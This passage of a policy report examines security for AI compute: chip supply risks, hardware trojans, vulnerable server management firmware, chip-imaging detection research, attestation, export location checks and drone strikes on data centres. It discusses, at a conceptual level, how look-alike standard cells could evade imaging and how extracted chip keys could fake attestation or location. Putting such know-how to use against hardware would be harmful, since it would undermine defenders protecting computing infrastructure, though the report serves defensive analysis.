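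A second supplier can help sooner if it already has factories. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 15% to 33% in a year, bringing it closer to the market leader, SK hynix (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Buyers now have a more even choice between the two, although both companies are South Korean.

Processors are harder to move to another manufacturer. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. But Counterpoint Research says Samsung is still trying to improve its yield, and Intel's capacity is limited. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, estimates that Intel's main line for these chips can process at most about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with about 90,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometre lines by the end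 of 2026. A customer also has to adapt its design to the new factory's process and test it again. Doing that work before a crisis is cheapest, but the customer then pays for a second version it may never need.

Stockpiles provide the quickest protection. A project with a million accelerators could keep another 100,000 in storage. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, these would cost $3 billion. If they lost half their value in two years, the reserve would have cost the project $1.5 billion over that time. It would cover failures and small losses, but it would not make up for a long halt in growth. While TSMC's production lines are full, storing accelerators also leaves fewer for research. Chipmakers have a stronger case for stockpiling gases, chemicals and spare parts, because these cost less and can keep whole factories running.

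### If advanced AI arrives soon

Harris and Harris argue that much of this may not matter if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) arrives within about two years of their April 2025 report. They think the United States probably already had enough accelerators to train it in that case. A project on that timetable should put more effort into protecting the machines it has than into building new factories that would open too late. For the same reason, they consider an attack on ASML a danger mainly if superintelligence arrives after 2027 or 2028.

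The argument for securing a supply of chips depends on how fast a project needs to grow. If its computing power would normally double every year, a three-month halt in deliveries would leave it with 84% of the computing power it had planned, a one-year halt with 50% and a two-year halt with 25%. A halt does little harm if the decisive work is only months away, but if that work is several years away, most of the accelerators it will need have not yet been made.

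A stoppage in Taiwan would hold back most Western companies at once, but Chinese companies that buy from SMIC could keep adding chips and gain on them. TrendForce found that SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, though much of that came from chips for ordinary electronics. The installed-chips argument is therefore weaker for a country that has a small lead over China and expects a long race.

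Harris and Harris argue that the investment would pay off even if superintelligence is decades away, because people already want more AI services than existing chips can supply cheaply. At worst, they expect something like the dot-com bust, which left behind fibre-optic cables that the internet later used as it grew. The comparison suits buildings and power lines better than accelerators, which become outdated within a few years. This is another reason to favour factories over large stockpiles of finished chips.

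## Checking chips and servers for tampering

A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip or component during design or manufacture. No update can remove a malicious circuit from a finished chip. The owner has to find the change before relying on the chip, or build the system so that the change can do little harm.

### Where a malicious change could enter

Many people handle a server before it runs a training job, and it keeps receiving new firmware (the low-level software stored in its devices) and spare parts for years afterwards.

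| Stage | Who could make the change | What it could let an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | An insider at the chip designer, or a supplier of design software or ready-made circuits | Put a hidden function in every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | Someone at the factory with access to the files or to the masks that carry the chip's pattern | Weaken a security check or make the chip fail on command |
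| Advanced packaging | Staff at the packaging plant | Add or swap a component inside the sealed package |
| Board assembly | The server maker or a subcontractor | Fit an extra or counterfeit part that reads or alters signals |
| Firmware updates | Someone who controls the vendor's update system | Change many machines after they have passed inspection |
| Shipping | Anyone who handles the crate | Alter machines bound for one chosen customer |
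| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Alter a machine already inside the secured site |

If an attacker changes a chip's design files, every buyer receives the altered chip and has a chance to find the change. An attacker who tampers with a shipment in transit can choose which buyer to target, and the tampering can be found only in that buyer's hardware.

Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that an intruder in an AI system may prefer slowing it down or making its answers less accurate to stealing from it. A chip that sometimes returns slightly wrong results could do more damage to a training run than one that stops working, because staff would notice the stopped chip at once.

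### The baseboard management controller

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor and works even when the server it manages is off. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe its powers in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Administrators use the BMC to read temperatures and power draw, restart machines and fix faults remotely. The BMC can also install firmware and control how the server starts. An attacker who takes over the BMC gains these powers, and security software running on the server may not detect the attack.

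Harris and Harris report that ASPEED supplies about 70% of the world's BMCs and that its chips are in all of Nvidia's own DGX AI servers. Some newer ASPEED controllers contain open-source processor cores that have received very little security review. Harris and Harris expect China to target ASPEED, but they name no case of a tampered controller. Their market-share figure shows how far a single compromise could spread but doesn't measure how likely one is.

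Guo and Tomlinson count firmware threats among the most significant facing AI data centres. Besides the BMC, they single out UEFI, the firmware that prepares a server's hardware and loads the operating system. Malicious code in UEFI can survive a reinstalled operating system, a new hard drive and a factory reset. They say such an attack is feasible for someone who rents a whole physical server or has already taken over its BMC.

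Attackers have already exploited a BMC flaw. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed that outsiders could bypass the login of MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. AMI released a patch. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The entry in NIST's public database, *CVE-2024-54085*, lists a deadline of 16 July for applying the vendor's fix or, if there was none, stopping use of the product. CISA's deadlines bind only US federal agencies, so a private AI project could have left its servers unpatched.

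Many owners leave old flaws unpatched. Researchers found more than 36,000 vulnerable baseboard management controllers (BMCs) reachable from the internet, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). In August 2026 the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. It also counted 86,000 exposed controllers, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. These surveys cover servers of every kind, and a competent AI project would keep its BMCs off the internet.

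UEFI has similar problems. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes a severity rating of 9.5 out of 10 for a flaw in boot firmware that most server vendors use. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported that an exploit was already circulating. An attacker can use this flaw or the one in MegaRAC without placing a spy in a factory. While genuine firmware contains such mistakes, attackers have little reason to accept the expense and risk of planting new ones.

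### Supplier inventories, samples and inspection

A buyer's first check is who made each part. *Security Architecture Overview*, a chapter of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, calls for an inventory that ranks components by how critical they are, lists of approved manufacturers and repeated assessments of each supplier. Suppliers must impose the same requirements on their subcontractors. An inventory can expose a counterfeit or a part from an unknown factory, and the owner can use it to find which machines to examine when a flaw becomes public. It does not reveal a dishonest employee at an approved supplier. The convicted TSMC engineers, for example, worked for companies that any buyer would have approved.

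Staff can inspect equipment for broken seals, compare a circuit board with a trusted example and X-ray it for extra parts. These inspections catch crude changes made during assembly, shipping or repair, but miss altered firmware and changes inside a chip.

No project can take apart every server, so it has to inspect a sample. If a share f of the servers is tampered with, and inspectors notice a tampered server with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

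1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose the inspection never misses an altered server (d = 1). If 1% of the servers are altered, a sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If an attacker has altered only 10 servers in a delivery of 100,000, the same sample has a 3% chance. Sampling is therefore good at finding bulk changes but poor at finding targeted ones. A change to the masks at a chip factory appears in every chip made from them, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspectors can detect the change.

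### Imaging chips against their design files

Designers build a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do a simple operation. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether microscope images could reveal altered cells in four real chips. The chips came from the manufacturing generations called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means finer features.

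The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files. It made ten changes to each chip's file, so that the real chip seemed to contain four added logic cells and six replaced ones. A second team, which did not know what had changed or where, ground and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. It then lined up the images with the design file and used software to compare them cell by cell.

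The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, missing only three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt on the chips caused 161 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* notes that one hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their software compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It builds a clean pattern for each type of cell from about 50 examples, then checks whether each cell on the chip matches the pattern for its own label better than any other. It found all 24 replaced cells.

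| Chip | Cells | Added cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

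The samples are tiny, so finding three of six replaced cells is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 88%. But inspectors can reject a chip without finding every altered cell. If a trojan needed two replaced cells and the software had an independent 50% chance of finding each, it would find at least one 75% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the attacker picks cells at random, as the 2023 team did. Dorschel and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the cell library. They scored pairs of cells by the share of vias that line up. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1, meaning that all their vias line up. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library had none. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite jobs, such as passing a signal on and reversing it. Better microscopes would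 reduce noise, but the cells are nearly the same shape. For these pairs the detection rate falls close to zero, and imaging more chips doesn't raise it.

To show why look-alike cells matter, researchers designed two versions of a small processor in which two or three swapped cells defeat the check on which programs may use protected functions. They did not manufacture either version. They also tested leaving look-alike cells out of the design as a remedy. An attacker could still swap cells, but the new cell would look different from the one it replaced. At 28 nanometres, this removed nine types of cell and increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. These increases are so small that designers of sensitive chips have little reason to keep the look-alike cells.

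### Why these results may not carry over to accelerators

Current accelerators come from the 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre generations, which are much finer than any chip in either study. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells looked more alike at 28 nanometres than in the three older generations, and they predict that the trend will continue. They had only one 28-nanometre library, so their prediction is a reasonable guess.

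The other difficulty is the size of modern chips. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. An H100 processor covers about 810 square millimetres, 842 times as much. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years. The 2026 method would raise roughly 77,000 false alarms over that area. Finer features would also need sharper images, which take longer. A laboratory could share the work among many microscopes, but Becker, a co-author of both studies, told the trade-fair magazine COMPAMED that a better microscope costs millions of dollars. Imaging limits the speed more than the software does, since Dorschel and colleagues analysed the 28-nanometre chip on a laptop in about a day.

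Imaging is harder on chips from some of the newest factories, which now run power wiring across the back of the chip, the side that Puschner and colleagues photographed. Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can check a production batch by sampling it but can't check the accelerators that go into service.

An AI project may not have the design file it needs for the comparison. Google has the files for its TPUs, but a company that buys from Nvidia would need Nvidia's help. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the file is clean. If an insider had altered the design before it went to the factory, the chip would match the file and the comparison would miss the change.

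### Electrical tests

Factories already feed test signals into finished chips and check the outputs. The tests are cheap and leave the chip intact, so a buyer can run them on every unit. They catch ordinary defects and trojans that change the chip's normal behaviour.

Tests that run the chip are much weaker against a trojan that waits for a rare trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years on average to hit it. Testers can also compare a chip's power use or radio emissions with those of a trusted chip, but two altered cells among 1.5 million make very little difference to either. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routinely running such tests in addition to imaging, but warn against replacing imaging with them.

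Buyers without design files need ways to test a chip without knowing its internal design. *COVERT* (2026) proposes testing commercial processors by trying to trigger many different events inside them, in the hope of activating a hidden trojan.

### Signed firmware, roots of trust and attestation

Once a server is running, its owner can check its firmware far more often than its circuits. The vendor signs each firmware file with a secret key, and the device won't install a file without a valid signature, so an update altered on its way to the customer is rejected. A signature proves who issued the code but not that the code is safe. The flawed versions of MegaRAC, for example, came from AMI itself. An attacker who stole the vendor's key could also sign malicious code.

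A hardware root of trust is a small component whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. When a server starts, this component checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson consider this effective against attacks on UEFI. It fails if the root of trust is itself malicious, and it cannot detect a trojan in the processor because it checks only code.

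Attestation lets a machine prove its state to a remote computer. The remote computer sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, signs the fingerprint and the number with a private key stored in its chip, and sends back the result. The remote computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old valid answer. Unlike physical inspection, attestation can reveal altered or outdated firmware across thousands of machines in minutes.

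Attestation depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracts the key can make false statements that appear to come from the chip. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. *Security Architecture Overview* identifies a gap in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which rely on protected hardware in the server's main processor to verify their code. A compromised main processor could therefore undermine the accelerator's checks. The chapter adds that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks, so attestation offers less assurance after an untrusted party has had physical access to a machine.

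### Monitoring machines in use

A trojan that passes every earlier check may still be detectable once it activates. Operators can watch for a BMC that contacts an unfamiliar address, firmware that changes without a work order or a server that draws more power than its neighbours. They can also repeat a small share of calculations on a second machine and compare the results.

Large AI sites already need some of these checks because chips can produce errors even when nobody has tampered with them. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass factory tests and later produce wrong results without any error message, a problem known as silent data corruption. Google counters it with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, which would also catch some sabotage.

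Hardware failures are so common that sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Guo and Tomlinson say that failures happen daily at large AI sites, and sometimes hourly. An engineer who finds a bad accelerator will normally replace it and move on, so a project that wants to catch saboteurs has to keep some failed parts and examine them. Comparing the outputs of two machines won't reveal a trojan if both contain it and make the same mistake. Using a chip from another designer for the comparison would be a better check, but small differences in rounding make the results harder to compare. Monitoring cannot detect a trojan that is still dormant.

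### Evidence that such attacks happen

The best-known allegation is still in dispute. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued strong, specific denials, which the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt. A firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of its boards and found nothing malicious. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

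As the sampling formula shows, the outside test is weak evidence against a targeted attack. A stronger reason to doubt the story is that, years later, nobody has publicly produced an altered board, although the story implied that many existed and that several companies had found them. The allegation remains unproven, and the case for checking hardware should not rest on it.

Other cases are much better established. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and fitting it with surveillance implants. In September 2024, pagers that Israeli intelligence had filled with explosives before delivery blew up across Lebanon. So states have tampered with products during both manufacture and shipping. CISA's listing of the MegaRAC flaw shows that attackers also target BMCs in service.

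No one has publicly confirmed a case of a trojan being added to a commercial chip during fabrication. This may be because such attacks are difficult and easier ones work, but some may also have gone undetected, since few buyers look and the best published imaging method would miss a well-chosen swap. A sensible project would spend first on securing firmware, shipping and repair, where the evidence of tampering is strongest, and treat tampering during fabrication as less likely but much harder to undo.

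### Full control or layered checks

A former intelligence official, applying the standard used for weapons of mass destruction, told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. Harris and Harris agree that screening hardware on arrival is not enough against an attacker such as China that controls much of the supply chain, though they redacted the techniques that led them to this view. The published research gives the official some support, since Dorschel and colleagues concede that there is no practical defence against a chip factory that is wholly malicious and free to change anything.

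Full control of the supply chain would take far longer than most AI projects can wait, as TSMC's slow expansion in Arizona shows. It would make tampering harder but would not rule it out, because a foreign state can bribe or threaten people who work in domestic factories. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. For baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the chips used to manage servers remotely, their interim advice includes making suppliers disclose where they buy the chips and using several suppliers, including for firmware.

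The alternative is to assume that some parts are compromised and design the system to stay secure anyway. *Security Architecture Overview* requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.01%. The benefit shrinks if both suppliers buy the same chip from the same factory. A project can also confine BMCs to a separate network, so that a malicious one cannot send data to an attacker.

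This approach works less well for accelerators. An accelerator has to decrypt the model weights to compute with them, even when confidential computing hides them from the rest of the server, so a second device cannot make up for a compromised accelerator. Isolation is also a better defence against theft than against sabotage, because a trojan that steals weights needs a way to send them out, while one that corrupts a training run or shuts down a chip can do damage inside a sealed building.

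One way to combine the two views is to reserve full control for the parts where it is affordable. Harris and Harris want a simple, easily audited BMC from a secure source as a drop-in replacement for ASPEED's, with government purchase guarantees to create demand. A BMC does not need the latest manufacturing process. If a trusted factory made one at 40 nanometres, without look-alike cells, inspectors could check samples with methods that found every altered cell at that size in both studies. Its firmware would need just as much scrutiny. OpenBMC is open-source firmware that anyone can inspect, yet *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reported critical flaws in how it checks logins and limits users' permissions.

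## Location checks and remote off switches in chips

Some governments and researchers want chipmakers to build controls into accelerators openly, unlike hardware trojans, which are secret. An exported chip might report its location, limit what its owner can run on it or shut down on a remote command. People often treat these controls as one feature in public debate, although they carry very different risks for the owner.

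### Reporting, limiting and disabling

Location reporting gives an exporter or regulator evidence of roughly where a chip is. The chip keeps working whatever the evidence shows.

Usage limits restrict the jobs a chip can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions in text, which contains little data, but it could not take part efficiently in a training run spread over many such groups. They also describe a secure processor beside the accelerator that controls which other chips it can connect to, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

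Remote disabling stops the chip altogether. If it relies on a simple stop command, a smuggler could keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the internet. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence would stop when the licence ran out, even offline, but if the licensing service failed, every honest customer's chip would stop too.

Geofencing combines two of these functions, since a geofenced chip checks its location and does not work outside an approved area. A chip can also check its location without restricting where it works.

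### Measuring distance by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and the network equipment and the chip take time to respond.

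Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a signal through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan, though it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Radio is faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even with a perfectly straight radio link, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away.

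A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from a server than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Checks near a border need servers close by. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 km from China, so a useful check there would need a server in or near the city and a reply within about a millisecond.

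The calculation also assumes that the reply comes from the right chip, so a smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location. As an alternative, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspections could start immediately, but the host country has to let the inspectors in. Inspections would also suit air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection and so could not answer a remote server.

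### The scale of smuggling

Smugglers typically declare that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location software, so it would benefit from a tracking requirement, but other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling.

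FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or fewer at black-market prices. The group also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

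In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. These are allegations, and the amounts alleged may not match the number of chips that arrived.

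Location checks would help most with this kind of reshipping. If a reseller in Malaysia bought 5,000 accelerators and 2,000 never responded to a nearby server, officials would know where to send an inspector. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, argues that they would let the US export control agency focus its limited resources on smuggling. The group also expects the checks to increase legal exports, because officials could approve more sales without losing track of the chips.

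Location checks would not stop every way around the export rules. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's exports would not have exposed those orders. A location check also does not reveal a Chinese company that rents accelerators over the internet, because the chips are where the exporter said they would be.

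American officials cannot seize smuggled chips they detect in China, so location checks work mainly by exposing the reseller before the next shipment. The best argument for a remote off switch is that it could also disable chips that have already been smuggled, making them worth little to their buyers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips verify that nobody has diverted the chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders later added it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The next day The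 Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out detailed requirements for location checks in June. It would accept several kinds of check, including visits to count the chips, statements from trusted companies that still control them, and timed replies to a server. The Commerce Department would have 210 days after the Act became law to report on the options and a year to impose the first requirements, using techniques already feasible when the Act passed. It could waive the requirements under certain conditions, including a finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

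The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require an off switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This matters to foreign buyers, but another law could still authorise an off switch, or a company could add one by choice.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the checks would be too weak and too slow. Rehman, who has no legal training, compared the committee's March text with the original bill. The deadline for the first requirements had grown from 180 days to a year, and stronger measures might take about four years. Visits would be optional and "periodic", but not necessarily unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Rehman's reading of the deadlines fits the June text, although the department could act sooner.

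The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia staff had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

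Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system uses signal delay and other data from servers and covers more than 100,000 accelerators. This makes basic location checks look practical, but it does not show that they would withstand a state trying to defeat them.

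### Which objections apply to which function

An off switch is attractive to attackers because one stolen key or one rogue employee could stop many machines. A project can keep spare accelerators for ordinary breakdowns, but spares with the same switch could be turned off too. A mistake by the supplier could do as much damage as an attack.

Buyers also have to consider the supplier's government. A country that runs its hospitals, tax office or armed forces on imported accelerators might give way in a trade dispute if the exporting country could turn the chips off, whether or not it ever did.

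Location reporting avoids these dangers but has its own problems. The June text would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported chip that the Act covers. This record would help investigators, but a spy who copied it would learn where many countries keep their computing power. The table lists the main objections separately.

| Objection | Location reporting | Usage limits | Remote disabling |
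|---|---|---|---|
| New code may contain flaws that attackers can exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders learn where the chips are | Yes | Only if the limit depends on location | Only if the switch depends on location |
| An isolated site cannot use it | Yes, for remote checks; no, for inspections | Not if the limit is built in | Yes, if the chip needs a licence renewed online |
| A stolen key or a mistake can stop honest work | No | Some of it | All of it |
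| A foreign government can threaten to withdraw computing power | No | In part | Yes |

The entries for location reporting apply to software that only reports location. If the supplier can update that software remotely without the owner's consent, it could later add a usage limit or an off switch. A buyer therefore needs to know who controls updates as well as what the current version does.

### The H20 dispute

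In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" (hidden ways into a chip) in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

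Nvidia denied the accusation. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that Nvidia's chips had off switches and opposed them in principle, arguing that any built-in remote control would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He also rejected a comparison with the features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

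Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20 afterwards. But in January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own. Fear of back doors evidently did not lead China to rule out Nvidia's chips, and the questioning in 2025 may have been partly meant to favour Chinese suppliers.

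The dispute then moved to the American bills, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July. In December Washington was still approving some H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills would block sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

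Nvidia's tracking rule of November 2026 weakens Reber's comparison with phones, because the affected cloud companies can no longer choose whether to install the software. The rule is still consistent with Nvidia's promise to have no off switch.

### What a buyer state can ask for

A state that buys foreign accelerators can ask for open firmware, where the supplier publishes the code. The state's engineers could compile the code themselves and use attestation to confirm that the chips run the same version. This would expose a shutdown command in the firmware but not one built into the circuits.

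The buyer can also ask for local keys, so that no update or shutdown command takes effect without its signature. The exporter will not want the buyer to be able to remove the location check. Requiring signatures from both would solve this, because neither side could change the firmware alone. But a buyer who loses the key or delays approval would be left with unpatched flaws.

A right to inspect would let the state examine what the chips send to the location server. The state could also run a sample of chips offline for six months, which would reveal any licence that expired within that time. A command triggered by a rare signal would be much harder to find, like other hidden functions. The state might also want to run the location server itself, especially if its laws restrict sending data abroad. The exporter would then have to trust the server's clock, so the two sides might need to run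 the server together.

Buying from several suppliers limits how much one company can switch off. If a state divided its computing power equally among three, the loss of one would leave it with two-thirds. But Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American, so an order from the US government could affect all three. Adding Chinese accelerators would reduce that risk but would give the Chinese government similar leverage, and engineers would have to adapt their software to another kind of chip. Few states buy enough accelerators to insist on all these terms, and while chips are scarce, a supplier can sell to someone else.

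## Protecting the site from physical attack and damage

Destroying a data centre's building stops the accelerators inside, even if they have no remote off switch. Damage to its power, cooling or network links can also shut it down. Attacks in two wars in 2026 showed how long such damage can last.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

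Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). One site lost 14 racks of servers, and its fire suppression system flooded other equipment, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Cooling failures added to the problems. At one UAE site, firefighters switched off both the mains supply and the backup generators, 404 Media reported in *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

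Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that one accident should not close two of them. The strikes badly impaired two of the three UAE zones. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Careem, a Dubai company, restored its services by moving them overnight to other Amazon regions.

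Repairs went slowly. On 3 March Amazon reported progress at the UAE sites, but in April a second Bahrain zone failed after further strikes, taking the whole region offline. At the end of April Amazon, which had already waived about $150 million in charges for March, warned customers to expect several more months of disruption. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Haranas reported that most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

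The strikes also affected investment. Pure Data Centre Group, a developer, paused its projects in the Middle East. The UAE is revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to six anonymous sources cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. The original plan covered 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but the government will now probably spread most of the project over several places. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is going ahead with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Amazon says it will stay in both countries.

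### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days: Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet.

The first strike started a fire and shut down the whole Sasovo site but injured nobody, Meduza reported in *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The second disabled several modules at Kaluga, and the third closed the Vladimir site. Russians could not call taxis, make payments, order deliveries or check their email through Yandex. Banks, shops and news sites that rented its servers also failed.

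Yandex had prepared for a smaller emergency with regular drills in which it shut down one of its six sites and moved the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the third strike, its cloud storage platform went into emergency mode. One industry analyst took this to mean it had no spare capacity left.

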